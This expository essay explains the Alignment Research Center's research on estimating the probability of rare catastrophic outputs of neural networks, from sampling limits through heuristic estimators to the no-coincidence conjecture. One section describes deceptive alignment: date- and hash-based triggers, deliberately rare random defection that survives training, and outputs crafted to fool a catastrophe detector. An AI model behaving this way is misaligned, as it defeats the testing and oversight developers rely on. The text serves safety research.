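# Heuristic explanations and low probability estimation as safety assurance for individual neural networks

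## Why testing cannot vouch for rare failures, and what is proposed instead

Low probability estimation is the problem of estimating how often a machine learning model will produce a kind of output that is too rare to turn up in tests. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California, wants to solve it by analysing the model's internals. Its researchers hope to explain why a network behaves as it does, in a formal language that an algorithm can read, and to compute the chance of an unacceptable output from that explanation. This is called a heuristic explanation because it supports an estimate without proving it, and further argument can overturn it. Success would give a per-model assurance, which is a justified claim about how one trained network will behave, based on an analysis of that network.

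### What random testing can measure

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. It passes an input, such as a user's request turned into a list of numbers, through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear rule. The last layer gives the output, which in a language model is a score for every word or word fragment that could come next. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them in many small steps to improve the average result on a set of examples. Anyone with the finished weights can read them all, but they come with no description of the procedure they carry out, so developers mostly learn what a network does by running it.

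An input distribution assigns a probability to each possible input. Random sampling means drawing inputs from that distribution, running the network on each and counting how often a given behaviour occurs. This works very well for common behaviours. Ten thousand samples are enough to estimate a rate near one half to within about a percentage point, however complicated the network is.

Random tests give only weak evidence about rare failures. Suppose that 10,000 tests produce no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.0003. So at the 95% confidence level, the tests rule out only failure rates above roughly 3 in 10,000. A model with that failure rate would fail about 300,000 times in a billion uses. In general, n tests without a failure give an upper bound of about 3/n. A developer would therefore need three billion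 such tests to show that a billion uses should bring no more than one failure on average, and nearly sixty billion to show that the chance of any failure in those uses is at most 5%.

A billion uses is a realistic figure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that models now receive billions of queries a day, so even rare worst-case behaviours will occur. They add that current safety evaluations concentrate on which inputs lead to harm and neglect the randomness in the model's output. The same arithmetic applies with this randomness included, because we can treat the random bits as part of the input.

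The bound of 3/n is only an upper limit. The true rate may be far lower, but the tests cannot show whether it is. Wu and Hilton (2024) note in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that when the probability is well below 1/n, the observed frequency is almost always zero. A record with no failures is therefore consistent with both a rate of 1 in 10^10 and a rate of 1 in 10^20. At a billion uses a day, the first rate means a failure about every ten days, and the second means practically never.

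### Changed inputs and deceptive alignment

All of this assumes that the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the test inputs, which is often false. People search for "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, and an input that would come up once in a trillion ordinary conversations can become common once somebody posts it online. Hilton's main reason for caring about tiny probabilities, in *Low probability estimation* (2025), is that they can rise a great deal when the input distribution changes.

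Developers respond with red teams, who search for inputs that cause bad behaviour, and with adversarial training, which adds those inputs to the training data. Mark Xu's 2024 post for the Alignment Research Center, *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, describes how these methods can still miss failures. Users may give the model kinds of input that the red team never considered. Attackers may try harder than the red team did. A capable model may also avoid bad behaviour when its inputs suggest that it is in training.

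That last possibility is deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well in training and testing because doing so serves a different goal, which it will pursue later. Hilton's toy example is a model that infers the current year from its input documents. Before 2032 it behaves exactly as its developers intend, and from 2032 on it does something else entirely. To catch this by testing, a red team would have to get the model to infer that the year is 2032. Changing the dates on some newspaper articles would probably not work, because an intelligent system can spot the inconsistencies. A trigger based on a cryptographic hash function is harder still to find, because such a function is quick to compute but infeasible to run backwards. If the model misbehaves only when its input hashes to a long string of zeros, nobody may be able to produce an input that triggers the behavior.

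A deceptive model might not even need to recognise a test. Xu points out that it could act catastrophically at random, at a rate low enough to survive training but high enough to succeed eventually, because it spends far more time in use than in training. For example, a model that acts catastrophically in 1 in 100 million episodes has about a 90% chance of getting through ten million training episodes without doing so, but would cause about ten catastrophes in a billion uses.

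Wu and Hilton treat deceptive alignment as a possibility, but the case for estimating small probabilities does not depend on it. The large number of inputs a model receives, and changes in those inputs, are reason enough. Deceptive alignment matters to ARC's programme because more testing of the same kind helps least against it.

### The catastrophe detector

To estimate the probability of a catastrophe one first has to say what counts as one. ARC's device is a catastrophe detector, a classifier C that takes a model's output and returns 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. Write M for the model, x for an input and D for the input distribution. The safety question then becomes a question about a single number:

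Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D.

Xu's post uses "catastrophic" only for behaviour that must never occur in the real world, such as an engineering assistant giving someone the design for a doomsday device. The term does not cover a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian.

Nobody has built a satisfactory detector of this kind. By default, Xu imagines a weaker AI system that its developers trust and give every advantage they can. It has more time to think than M had, can question M about each part of M's proposal, can run its own experiments to check the answers, and is told to flag whatever it does not understand. Wu and Hilton give a simpler example. The event "the model writes buggy code" can be formalised by giving the code to GPT-4, asking whether it contains bugs, and counting the cases where the reply ends in yes. This defines the event exactly, even if GPT-4 is sometimes wrong about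 bugs.

Xu assumes that running the detector on every output to block the bad ones would take too many resources, and adds that blocking an action could itself be catastrophic in a high-stakes situation with no safe fallback. Where filtering takes few resources and refusal is harmless, filtering remains the obvious choice, and there is less need to estimate the probability of failure.

The detector can miss catastrophic actions or flag harmless ones. If M is much more capable than the detector, it may find catastrophic actions that look innocent. The estimate will then be a poor guide to the true rate, but it will still be higher for a deceptive model than for a benign one as long as the detector has some small chance of recognising these actions. The method fails if M can identify catastrophic actions that the detector never recognises. It also fails if benign models trigger false alarms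 with odd but harmless outputs more often than deceptive models are caught, because the estimate then cannot separate the two. Xu thought ARC was more likely to fail at finding estimation methods than at specifying catastrophe, so ARC had not prioritised better detectors.

A good detector and a good probability estimate together would help distinguish deceptive models from benign ones when test results cannot. Even a deceptive model that is skilled at telling tests from real opportunities will presumably sometimes mistake a test for a real opportunity and act on it. A benign model has almost no chance of taking a catastrophic action by accident, because such actions are complicated. Both models may pass every test that is practical to run, yet their probabilities of acting catastrophically may differ by many orders of magnitude. Estimating this probability also makes the tester's job easier.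 Hilton suggests that instead of forging one perfect newspaper from 2032, she can randomise the president's name and every other detail she is unsure of, then ask for the probability of catastrophe across all the versions. With luck, at least one of them would have fooled the model.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

It is sometimes possible to estimate the probability of an event without ever finding an instance of it. For example, finding an input that gives a particular output of SHA-256, a standard hash function, is computationally infeasible, but as Wu and Hilton remark, the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function's outputs as random.

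The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example closer to the intended use. Suppose an analysis of the detector shows that it fires only when three separate conditions all hold, and an analysis of the model and its inputs shows that the three are independent. If each holds one time in a million, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^-18. Estimating this by sampling would take around 10^18 runs, while measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million. This reduction depends entirely on the claim of independence. If the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. The estimate is therefore reliable only if the analysis has found any important connections between the conditions.

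Real networks will not be so simple, and ARC expects an explanation of one to be as unreadable to people as the network itself, and perhaps as large. An algorithm called a heuristic estimator would use the explanation to compute the probability estimate. Most other research on the insides of networks aims instead to give people a partial understanding.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 post from the Alignment Research Center, gives the fullest recent version of the plan, though it presents its writer's own views and not the organisation's. Software monitors training, detects structure as it forms in the model, and converts that structure into advice for the estimator. The estimator combines this advice with a description of the inputs the model will receive and produces a probability of catastrophic failure. The developer then keeps training the model until the estimate is acceptably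 small.

### How the programme developed

Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI since 2017, founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021, as a visitor recounts in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025). METR, which tests the capabilities of AI systems, began inside ARC as ARC Evals but is now a separate organisation. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* traces ARC's theoretical work from a first report, on how to get a model to reveal what it knows, to *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), in which Christiano, Eric Neyman and Xu posed the problem of making heuristic explanations precise. Work on rare outputs followed in 2024. By then Christiano had left ARC, and he went on to work on AI safety in the US government.

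In 2025 ARC reorganised its research around the narrower goal of beating random sampling at estimating properties of a network's outputs. Christiano returned in 2026, and ARC's staff page lists him as executive director. Also in 2026, he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, one of the companies whose models such methods would have to assess.

### The argument in five premises

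Together, these texts suggest an argument that explaining a network can give a reason to trust it. The argument has five premises, and all of them must hold. For example, an excellent estimator does not help if the detector misses the catastrophe, and even a perfect detector does not help if nobody can find the explanation.

1. The behaviour has an explanation. Whenever a network does something that a naive calculation would not predict, some structure in the network accounts for it, and a text not much longer than the list of weights can set that structure out. This has to be true of the rare behaviour as well as the usual one.

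2. Someone can find the explanation at a cost comparable to that of training. It is little use for an explanation merely to exist. ARC hopes for an algorithm that builds one up alongside training, using no more than a fixed multiple of the computing time. If explaining a model costs as much as training it, the developer's bill doubles, which *Competing with sampling* calls "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe". A company in a close race might see it differently.

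3. An estimator that reads the explanation predicts rare outputs well. ARC's general conjecture, the matching sampling principle, promises only that such an estimator can equal random sampling at the same computing cost. For the events in question that is not enough, because sampling tells us next to nothing about them. ARC expects the extra accuracy to come from the large amount of structure in trained networks. Exact answers are in any case too much to ask, since the general problem is at least NP-hard, which means that no efficient method for it is likely to exist. "Well" has to mean well enough to notice a model that sometimes chooses catastrophe on purpose.

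4. Someone can specify the event and the inputs. The detector must recognise the outputs that matter, and the distribution must cover the situations the model will really meet. A deceptive model might be waiting for an occasion that it foresees and its testers do not. If the distribution leaves that occasion out, the estimate can be low, correctly computed and irrelevant. Real inputs also come as a heap of examples with no formula behind them, a difficulty to which ARC, on the 2026 account, had given very little concrete thought.

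5. A low estimate justifies relying on the model. An estimate is not a proven upper bound, and a consideration that the explanation left out could raise it. Training a model until its estimate is small also favours models that the estimator underrates, along with models that are really safe, so the estimator has to hold up under that pressure. And "low" depends on how much use the model will get: an estimate of one in a million, even if exactly right, means about a thousand catastrophes in a billion uses.

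## Heuristic arguments and the estimators that read them

ARC's explanations of networks would be one kind of heuristic argument. Mathematicians routinely use such arguments to estimate quantities they can prove little about. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) ask how many primes lie between e^N and e^N + 1000N when N is a billion. By the prime number theorem, about 1 in ln n of the whole numbers near n is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near e^N that is one in a billion, so an interval of a trillion numbers should contain about 1,000 primes. We can be quite confident that the true count is between 500 and 2,000. Proving this might require testing the numbers one by one, and each has more than 400 million digits.

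Mathematicians judge heuristic arguments by experience and intuition. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) asked whether an algorithm could judge them if they were written in a formal language.

### The presumption of independence

Their starting point is a default rule. If we have estimates for the probabilities of two events A and B but know nothing about how they relate, we estimate

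P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B).

The presumption of independence estimates the probability that events A and B both occur as the product of their probabilities. Likewise, it estimates the average of XY, for two quantities X and Y, as the average of X times the average of Y. If somebody points out a relation between them, the estimate has to change. The mathematician Terence Tao stated the rule in much the same form in a 2012 blog post. The argument for the rule is that we need some guess, and without further information we have no more reason to expect A and B to occur together than to expect them to exclude each other.

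The standard example of a heuristic argument concerns twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many. A random x up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, and so is x + 2. If we presume independence, both are prime with probability about 1/(ln N)^2, which gives about N/(ln N)^2 pairs up to N. That number grows without limit as N increases, so we would expect infinitely many pairs.

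The two events are related, and we can correct for this one small prime at a time. A prime x larger than 2 is odd, so x + 2 is also odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime as a random number. Divisibility by 3 has the opposite effect. A random number has a 2/3 chance of not being a multiple of 3. But a prime x larger than 3 leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 3, and a remainder of 1 makes x + 2 a multiple of 3. So x + 2 has only a 1/2 chance of not being a multiple of 3, and we multiply the estimate by (1/2)/(2/3) = 3/4. The factors for 5 and 7 are 15/16 and 35/36, and the factors for larger primes are even closer to 1. The product of all the factors is about 1.32, so the corrected estimate is 1.32 N/(ln N)^2. Counts of actual twin primes appear to agree with it, but a proof seems far off.

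The uncorrected argument fails badly for pairs x and x + 1. It treats each number as prime with probability about 1/ln N, so it again predicts about N/(ln N)^2 pairs, and infinitely many in all. In fact, one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. The correction factor for the prime 2 is therefore 0. Considering parity is enough to overturn the estimate, but nothing in the original calculation indicated the problem, and it had given infinitely many pairs a probability of 1.

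Christiano and colleagues distinguish between chance error and the error of missing a relation such as parity. The simple argument predicts about one twin prime pair between 10,000 and 10,100. There are four, starting at 10,007, 10,037, 10,067 and 10,091, which is rather high but not high enough to cast doubt on the argument. The probabilities that a heuristic argument produces account for chance error, but not for the possibility that the argument has missed a relation.

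Some relations are much harder to spot. Applied to the equation a^3 + b^3 = c^3, the presumption of independence predicts infinitely many solutions in positive whole numbers, though very sparse ones: about one with a and b up to 100, two up to 10,000 and three up to a million. A search up to a million finds none, which has a probability of about 5% under this estimate. In fact, the equation has no solutions. Every large solution would have to come from a smaller one by a fixed formula, so without small solutions there can be no large ones, and the estimated probability that a solution exists falls from 1 to 0. The same method did better on Euler's 1769 conjecture that three fourth powers never add up to another fourth power. It predicts infinitely many exceptions, again very sparse, and Noam Elkies found one in 1988. An overlooked relation inside a neural network could be as easy to notice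 as parity or as hard to find as the relation among the cubes, which took number theory to uncover.

How widely the rule applies is still a matter of judgement. Christiano and colleagues sampled Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than three quarters of the conjectures. They advise against taking the figure too seriously, because they had no formal standard to protect against their own bias.

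### What a heuristic estimator does

A proof checker is a program that takes a mathematical statement and a proof and reports whether the proof is valid. A heuristic estimator does the corresponding job for heuristic arguments. It takes a formally defined quantity X and a set of arguments π, which may be empty, and always returns a numerical estimate, written G(X | π). It does not look for arguments of its own, so the quality of its estimates depends on the arguments it receives. It must also be able to combine several arguments, because no heuristic argument is conclusive.

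Christiano and colleagues illustrate the intended behaviour with Y, the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point of √101, √102, ..., √120. Before any computation, each digit could be anything from 0 to 9, so the best guess for each is 4.5 and the estimate of Y is 20 × 4.5 = 90. An argument that computes the sixth digit of √101, which is 5, changes the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. A second computation shows that the digit for √102 is 4, and the estimate returns to 90. After all twenty computations, the estimate is 78, the exact value of Y. Y is fixed throughout, so each estimate is what someone who had done only the computations so far should expect.

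In 2022 Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a reasonable estimator should have. Its estimate of a constant should be that constant. Its estimate of a sum should be the sum of its estimates (linearity). If a proof shows that X is at least 0, some argument based on that proof should keep the estimate of X at 0 or above, whatever other arguments the estimator receives. Repeating or reordering arguments should not change the estimate, and neither should adding an irrelevant argument. The estimator should also presume that two quantities are independent unless the arguments give a reason to think they are related. Christiano and colleagues stated the last two properties only informally.

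Some simple estimators fail. Suppose that the only permitted arguments are proofs that X lies between two bounds, and that G returns the midpoint of the best bounds so far. Let A and B be two bits defined in such a complicated way that nobody can prove anything about them. Exactly one of the four products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) equals 1, so they add up to 1. But each product can only be proved to be 0 or 1, so G estimates each as 1/2, and the estimates add up to 2. A sensible estimate would be 1/4 for each. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties.

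### Mean and covariance propagation

They did have algorithms that work tolerably on simple cases. These algorithms estimate the average output of a circuit, which is a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications that starts from random inputs and constants. A neural network is similar, with the non-linear rules added.

Mean propagation goes through the circuit in order and assigns each intermediate value an estimated mean, written μ. The mean of a constant is the constant itself, and the mean of each input is known. For a sum, the algorithm adds the two means, which is always correct. For a product, it applies the presumption of independence and multiplies the means, which is correct only if the two factors are uncorrelated.

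Covariance propagation also keeps track of how values vary together. The covariance of two quantities, written σ, is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive if they tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance. For each new value, the algorithm computes a mean and a covariance with every earlier value j:

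| New value | Estimated mean | Estimated covariance with j |
|---|---|---|
| a constant c | c | 0 |
| a + b | μ_a + μ_b | σ_ja + σ_jb |
| a × b | μ_a μ_b + σ_ab | σ_ja μ_b + σ_jb μ_a |

The term σ_ab makes the estimated mean of a product exact, provided that the covariance is right. The covariance of a product with a third value depends on how all three values vary together, which the algorithm does not track. It therefore assumes that they follow a joint normal distribution (the bell curve in several dimensions), which adds the least structure beyond the means and covariances. A similar formula gives the variance of a product.

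The expression "x AND NOT x", where x is 0 or 1 with equal probability, is always 0. Written as arithmetic, it is x(1 − x). Both x and 1 − x have mean 1/2, so mean propagation estimates the mean of their product as 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Covariance propagation adds the covariance of x and 1 − x to this estimate. That covariance is −1/4, because x has variance 1/4, multiplying x by −1 flips the sign, and adding 1 changes nothing. The estimate is then 1/4 − 1/4 = 0, which is correct.

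Covariances describe relations between pairs of values, but some relations only appear among three or more. Let x and y be independent fair bits, and let w be 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Any two of x, y and w are independent, but the three are never all 1. If a circuit multiplies x by w and then multiplies the result by y, covariance propagation computes zero covariance at both steps and estimates the average output as 1/8, but the true average is 0. An algorithm has to track three-way relations to avoid this error, and cumulant propagation extends covariance propagation to do so.

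Christiano and colleagues found that covariance propagation was often much more reasonable than mean propagation on small random circuits and shallow neural networks. They could not turn this into a general guarantee, and it is easy to construct circuits on which the method does worse than making no correction.

Covariance propagation also takes time proportional to the square of the number of operations, because it tracks every pair. An argument π can reduce the work by listing the pairs that matter, so that the algorithm treats all the others as independent. Such a list is the simplest concrete example of what an explanation of a network might contain. However, tracking only some pairs can produce incoherent results, such as a negative estimate for the average of a square or a probability outside the range from 0 to 1.

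### Proofs, samples and heuristic arguments

Like a proof, a heuristic argument starts from the definition of the quantity, but it assumes independence where a proof would have to rule out every possible relation. This makes it far easier to find than a proof, but its conclusion, unlike a proven one, is always open to revision by later arguments.

Estimates from sampling are also open to revision, but for a different reason. If a circuit outputs 1 on each of 1,000 random inputs, that is strong evidence that it nearly always outputs 1. Christiano and colleagues concede that this evidence is more convincing than a heuristic argument for the same conclusion, because it can't have overlooked a key consideration. But it doesn't explain why the circuit behaves this way, and sampling would work equally well on a circuit scrambled beyond understanding. A fixed list of inputs that merely look random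 would give the same kind of estimate, so randomness is not what distinguishes sampling from heuristic arguments.

Sampling differs from deduction in using a few known cases to predict the rest. Suppose a sum has 2^256 terms, and the thousand we have computed all equal 7. Someone who reasons from samples concludes that the other terms are probably about 7 too, and estimates the sum at 7 × 2^256. An estimator that only deduces replaces its earlier guesses for those thousand terms with 7 and doesn't change its guesses for the others. Christiano and colleagues call such an estimator deductive, but admit that they cannot define the distinction formally. ARC's later term "mechanistic estimate" also lacks a formal definition.

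Deduction can take far less computation than sampling when an event is rare, as with the catastrophe detector that needs three independent conditions. Sampling would take about 2^256 runs to distinguish a probability of 2^−256 from one of 2^−512.

### True arguments that mislead

A valid argument can move the estimate further from the truth. Suppose that A, B and C are each either 1 or −1, and that we estimate their sum as 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C both happen to be −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has increased the error from 1 to 2. This is bad luck, and it will sometimes happen even when the search for arguments is unbiased.

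Someone who cherry-picks the arguments, supplying only those that push the estimate in one direction, can do far more damage. In the example of the twenty square roots, nine of the digits are 5 or more, and these nine add up to 60. Supplying only those nine computations moves the estimate to 60 + 11 × 4.5 = 109.5. Supplying only the other eleven, which add up to 18, moves it to 18 + 9 × 4.5 = 58.5. The true sum is 78, and the estimate without any arguments was 90, so either selection makes the estimate less accurate even though every computation is correct.

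The 2022 proposal therefore requires less than steady improvement. It should be possible to write down any sound heuristic argument so that the estimate stays close to the right value even if an adversary adds misleading arguments. In the digits example, the full set of twenty computations does this. Such an exhaustive argument is infeasible for a large network, and an explanation produced by optimisation could well be selective.

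As of 2024, it was undecided whether the estimator should detect the bias in a selective argument, or accept the argument and leave a separate measure of quality to mark it as poor. Christiano and colleagues consider the example of a sum in which an argument has computed all the positive terms and none of the negative ones. Surprise accounting, which penalizes an explanation for each computation it contains, is a candidate for the separate measure. It would not stop a selective argument from misleading the estimator, but it would help a search find better arguments.

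### Errors that nobody could have predicted

The six properties leave a great deal open, and the 2024 paper looks for a further property. ARC says most of the work dates from 2023. The idea comes from Bayesian reasoning, in which a person assigns probabilities and revises them as evidence arrives. She cannot foresee the direction of her next revision, because if she could, she would already have made it. By analogy, an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

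Christiano and colleagues propose two formal versions. Iterated estimation takes a set of arguments Π and a smaller set Π′ contained in it, and requires that

G( G(Y | Π) | Π′ ) = G(Y | Π′).

That is, when an estimator has received only Π′, its estimate of the output it would give after receiving all of Π should equal its current estimate. In the digits example, the estimate is 90.5 after the computation for √101, so the estimator should also estimate its next output, which takes in √102, at 90.5. That output will be 90, but this depends on the computation for √102, which the estimator has not yet received.

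Error orthogonality goes further. It requires that

G( (Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂ ) = 0

for any quantities X and Y and any sets Π₁ and Π₂ contained in Π. The first factor is the error in the estimate of Y. The second is an estimate of some other quantity X from the same arguments or fewer. If the estimator expected the two to be correlated, it could improve its estimate of Y by adding some multiple of its estimate of X, and it should have done so already.

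Both conditions require the estimator G to estimate its own output, which causes two problems. A programmer could satisfy iterated estimation by having G detect questions of this form and return the required answer, without making G any better at estimating. The conditions also give little help in designing G, because even the simplest equation that follows from them contains G's own code, which is what one is trying to find.

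The paper therefore tries a criterion called accuracy, which replaces the estimator's opinion of its errors with their actual average over many problems. Choose a distribution D over quantities Y, and a predictor X that is easy to compute from the definition of Y. An estimator f is X-accurate if

E[ (Y − f(Y)) × X ] = 0, averaged over D.

An estimator f of Y is X-accurate exactly when adding a multiple of X to f cannot reduce its average squared error. For X = 1, this means that the errors average zero. For X = f, it means that multiplying f by a constant would not reduce the average squared error, which the paper calls self-accuracy. For example, let Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent standard normal variables. The estimator 3c₂ is self-accurate and its errors average zero, but it is not c₁-accurate, because its error is 2c₁ and adding 2c₁ to the estimator would remove it.

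Accuracy also suggests a way to merge arguments. If several arguments each yield an estimate, linear regression finds the weighted sum of the estimates with the smallest average squared error, and that sum is accurate with respect to all of them.

### Two simple problems on which accuracy fails

Computing the weights by regression requires the correlations between the estimates, which can be infeasible to compute even in simple problems. Christiano and colleagues consider the average product of n normal variables with mean zero. The exact answer is a sum over every way of splitting the variables into pairs, where each term is the product of the pairs' covariances. The number of pairings grows from 3 for four variables to more than 650 million for twenty. A heuristic argument here is a compact description of some of the pairings, and its estimate is the sum over only those pairings.

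Merging two such arguments by regression requires knowing how many pairings they share. The paper proves that counting these is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, and nobody expects an efficient algorithm for that. The paper also conjectures, but does not prove, that no efficient method can merge the arguments accurately, even if it uses something other than a weighted sum. An approximate merge is possible by drawing pairings at random from one argument and checking how many belong to the other, but the bound on its running time can become exponential when the two arguments overlap almost completely.

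The second problem is the permanent of a square matrix. To compute it, we choose one entry from each row so that no two are in the same column, multiply them, and add up these products over all possible choices. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc. For large matrices it is #P-hard to compute. Different presumptions of independence give three quick estimates. The row estimate drops the requirement that the columns differ, which gives (a + b)(c + d)/2 for the 2×2 matrix. The column estimate drops the requirement that the rows differ and gives (a + c)(b + d)/2. The matrix estimate drops both requirements and gives (a + b + c + d)²/8. Each estimate can miss information that another includes. If the top row is (1, 1) and the bottom row is (0, 0), the permanent and the row estimate are both 0, but the column and matrix estimates are both 1/2.

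For matrices with random normal entries, regression merges the three estimates accurately. But for a 3 × 3 matrix with a single 1 and eight 0s, the merged estimate is negative. The row and column estimates are both 0, and the regression formula subtracts a multiple of the matrix estimate, which is slightly positive. An estimator should respect simple proofs, such as the proof that a matrix without negative entries cannot have a negative permanent.

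For matrices without negative entries, a more natural merge multiplies the row estimate by the column estimate and divides by the matrix estimate. This is the same as starting from the matrix estimate and applying one correction factor for the rule about rows and another for the rule about columns. The result is never negative, and the merge also follows from a further presumption of independence. However, it is neither right on average nor self-accurate over any natural distribution that Christiano and colleagues know of, because it multiplies corrections and accuracy depends on adding them.

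They reject accuracy as a result. Their most general objection is that accuracy depends on the distribution D, whose choice seems arbitrary. An estimator for one particular network should not depend on which other networks someone chose to consider.

### What remains undefined, and what came next

An estimator can satisfy the two older properties, linearity and respect for proofs, and still be unreasonable. Eric Neyman's doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), studies the same problem for logical circuits. As Christiano and colleagues report, its algorithm treats these properties as constraints and finds estimates that satisfy them all. But the estimates change when someone adds an argument that contains no information. Nobody knows whether adding iterated estimation and error orthogonality would exclude such estimators, or whether a programmer could meet those conditions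 too by treating a few questions as special cases. Christiano and colleagues' 2024 paper gives neither an estimator nor a formal version of unpredictable errors that they find satisfactory.

The paper proposes a change of approach, called activation modelling, in which an explanation is a statistical model of how a network's activations are distributed in each layer. Activations are the numbers the layers pass on while the network processes an input. A training process would search for a model that accounts for the behaviour and whose layers are consistent with one another. Normal distributions are the obvious starting point, but they are too simple to explain everything a network does. The search therefore needs a richer family of models, as well as a suitable training objective, and the paper had neither. ARC described activation modelling and heuristic estimation as two perspectives on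 the same underlying approach.

In 2025, ARC reorganised around the goal of beating random sampling, which also changed the test for estimators. A researcher can measure whether an algorithm estimates a network's average output more accurately than sampling does with the same amount of computing, and does not first have to settle what makes an estimator reasonable.

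## Whether every surprising fact has an explanation

A heuristic estimate can be wrong because it leaves out a relation such as parity. The first premise of ARC's argument is that a reasonably short text can always describe what such an estimate leaves out. ARC derives this premise from the no-coincidence principle, the claim that every sufficiently surprising mathematical fact has a reasonably short explanation.

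### Gowers's question

The principle comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* (2023), he asks why his colleagues are so confident of things that nobody has proved. For example, almost everyone believes that π is normal, which means that every string of digits occurs in its decimal expansion as often as it would in a random sequence. Yet nobody can even rule out that all the digits are 0 or 1 from some point on.

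Gowers gives a two-step argument. First, if the digits were biased, there would have to be a reason. Second, nearly all the reasons he can imagine would produce a bias that shows up within the first million digits, but 62.8 trillion digits show no sign of one. He finds the second step less convincing, because some patterns last a long time before they break. The number e^(π√163) is 262537412640768743.99999999999925..., so anyone who stopped after twelve decimal places would take it for a whole number. This near miss also has a reason, which is that the number is the sum of a series whose first two terms are 640320³ and 744 and whose other terms are all tiny.

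Gowers limits the principle to "natural" statements. ARC wants a criterion that does not depend on mathematicians' taste, and Hilton proposes using the statement's complexity. Ten bits can specify any one of about a thousand statements. If each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by chance, and those ten need no further explanation. The principle applies only when a coincidence is so unlikely that chance would probably not produce even one among all the candidates.

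A neural network could therefore fail in ways that have no explanation. If there are a billion equally simple ways for it to go wrong, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of arising by accident, we should expect about a thousand of them to occur by chance alone. But a model that plans a catastrophe would require far too many coincidences to arise this way.

### A version for circuits

Eric Neyman stated a formal version in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). It concerns reversible circuits, which turn strings of 3n bits into strings of 3n bits and never give the same output for two different inputs. A circuit C has property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that ends in n zeros.

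Suppose that n = 20 and the circuit shuffles the strings at random. About a trillion inputs (2^40) end in twenty zeros, and each has about a one-in-a-million chance of producing an output that also ends in twenty zeros. We would expect about a million such cases, and the probability of none is about e^(−2^20), or roughly 1 in 10^455,000. Neyman suggests drawing random circuits with n² layers of n small gates each. For n = 20 there are fewer than 10^70,000 of these, so chance alone should not produce even one circuit with property P.

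Such circuits do exist, however. One of them flips every bit, so that an input ending in zeros gives an output ending in ones. It has P for an obvious reason, and the conjecture is that every circuit with P has some reason that an algorithm can check. More exactly, there is a verifier V that receives a circuit C and a text π, runs in polynomial time (at most some fixed power of the input's length) and meets two conditions:

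- For every C that has P, V accepts some π whose length is polynomial in the size of C.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, V accepts no π at all.

Neyman thinks a π barely longer than the circuit's description would probably be enough. ARC needs something like this because it hopes for explanations about as long as the list of weights.

An earlier draft used ordinary circuits and the property of returning 1 on every input. It failed because many random circuits return the same value on every input, so the property is not surprising. A verifier could also ignore π and try a few inputs. This does not work for P, because in a typical circuit only about one in 2^n of the relevant inputs breaks the property, so for large n a sample would look the same whether or not the circuit had P. Rare failures are hard to detect by sampling for the same reason.

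The calculation assumes that random reversible circuits behave like random shuffles. Cryptographers make similar assumptions. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues use one to scramble programs, and it builds on an earlier conjecture by Gowers. Hilton says ARC would have to abandon its own conjecture if P turned out to be common among random circuits.

### Why this is less than a proof

A single bad input shows that a circuit lacks P, but showing that a circuit has P means ruling out all 2^(2n) relevant inputs, and there may be no short way to do that. If the conjecture required V to reject every circuit without P, instead of 99% of random circuits, an accepted π would prove that the circuit has P, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Roughly, NP = coNP means that any type of yes-or-no question with a short, checkable proof for every "yes" also has one for every "no". Most complexity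 theorists believe this is false, and so does ARC.

We can turn any circuit that outputs 0 or 1 into a reversible circuit that leaves its last n bits unchanged when the original circuit outputs 1 and flips them when it outputs 0. The new circuit has P exactly when the original never outputs 1. A perfect verifier could therefore certify that a circuit never outputs 1, however complicated the circuit was.

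The weaker condition lets V accept circuits that only might have P. Neyman's example is a circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n without any visible pattern. Only 2^n different cases matter, each with a 2^−n chance of breaking P, so P holds with probability about 1/e, or 37%. V has to accept the circuits of this kind that have P, and since nothing else distinguishes them from the other 63%, V will presumably accept those as well.

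This limits how useful the conjecture would be for safety assurance. An accepted π shows that a circuit is unusual in a way that could produce P, but P may still be more likely false than true. The estimator that ARC wants would have to return 37% here, and the conjecture does not provide such a number. It does not even require π to describe the circuit's structure, although Neyman hopes for a verifier that works that way.

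### Random networks as a baseline

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) move the question from circuits to neural networks in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*. To call a network's behaviour a coincidence, we need to know what to expect by chance, so they ask when a network with random weights behaves like a random function.

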